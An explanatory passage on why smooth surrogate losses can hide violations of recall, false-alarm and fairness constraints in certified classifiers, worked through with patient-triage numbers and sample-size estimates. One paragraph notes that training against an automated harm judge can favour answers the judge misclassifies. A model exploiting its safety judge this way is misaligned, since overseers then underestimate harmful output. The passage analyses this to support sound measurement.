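Error rates change in jumps, so developers usually train with a smooth substitute for them. *PACMAN* (2021) studies the mismatch between the logarithmic loss that networks minimise and the error rate that people care about. Rahimi and colleagues point out that the standard theory justifies convex substitutes only for the main prediction error. There is generally no such theory for constraints on recall, false alarms or fairness, so a model may satisfy the substitute constraint but violate the real one.

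Suppose a network assigns each patient a probability p of being sick and flags the patient if p is at least 1/2. For sick patients, a natural substitute for the missed-case loss is 1 − p. If p is 0.49 for 18% of sick patients and 1 for the rest, the average substitute loss is 9.2%, so the network appears to meet a 10% limit on missed cases even though it misses 18% of sick patients.

A substitute is safe for a cap if it is never smaller than the real loss. 2(1 − p) is safe because 1 − p is more than 1/2 whenever the network misses a patient. The logarithmic loss divided by ln 2 is also safe, but it has no upper limit, so the developer must clip it before using Hoeffding's inequality. A safe substitute isn't enough for a constraint on the difference between groups. If p is just under 1/2 for 20% of sick men, 0 for 10% of sick women, and 1 for all other sick patients, the average of 1 − p is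 about 10% in both groups, even though the network misses 20% of the sick men and 10% of the sick women.

An automated judge of harmful answers is also a proxy. The true rate of harmful answers is at most the share of answers the judge flags plus the share that are harmful but not flagged. The developer has to estimate the second share on answers from the final model, because training against the judge can favour the answers it gets wrong. These problems affect the certificate only if the developer computes it with the proxy. A developer can train with any loss and then measure the real one on held-out data.

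### Requirements that nobody listed

A guarantee that a classifier meets four constraints covers only those four and whatever follows from them. For example, if a hospital's missed-case rate is at most 15%, the rate for a group that makes up a share q of its sick patients is at most 15%/q. This bound exceeds 100% for any group smaller than 15% of the sick, so it doesn't limit the rate for that group.

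Suppose 5% of sick patients have a heart attack without chest pain. The classifier could miss all of them at every hospital and still meet the four constraints. Adding a fifth limit for these patients across the group would raise the number of held-out records needed per constraint from about 880 to about 920. The fifth sample is harder to obtain, because the hospitals would have to search the records of about 18,400 sick patients to find 920 of them.
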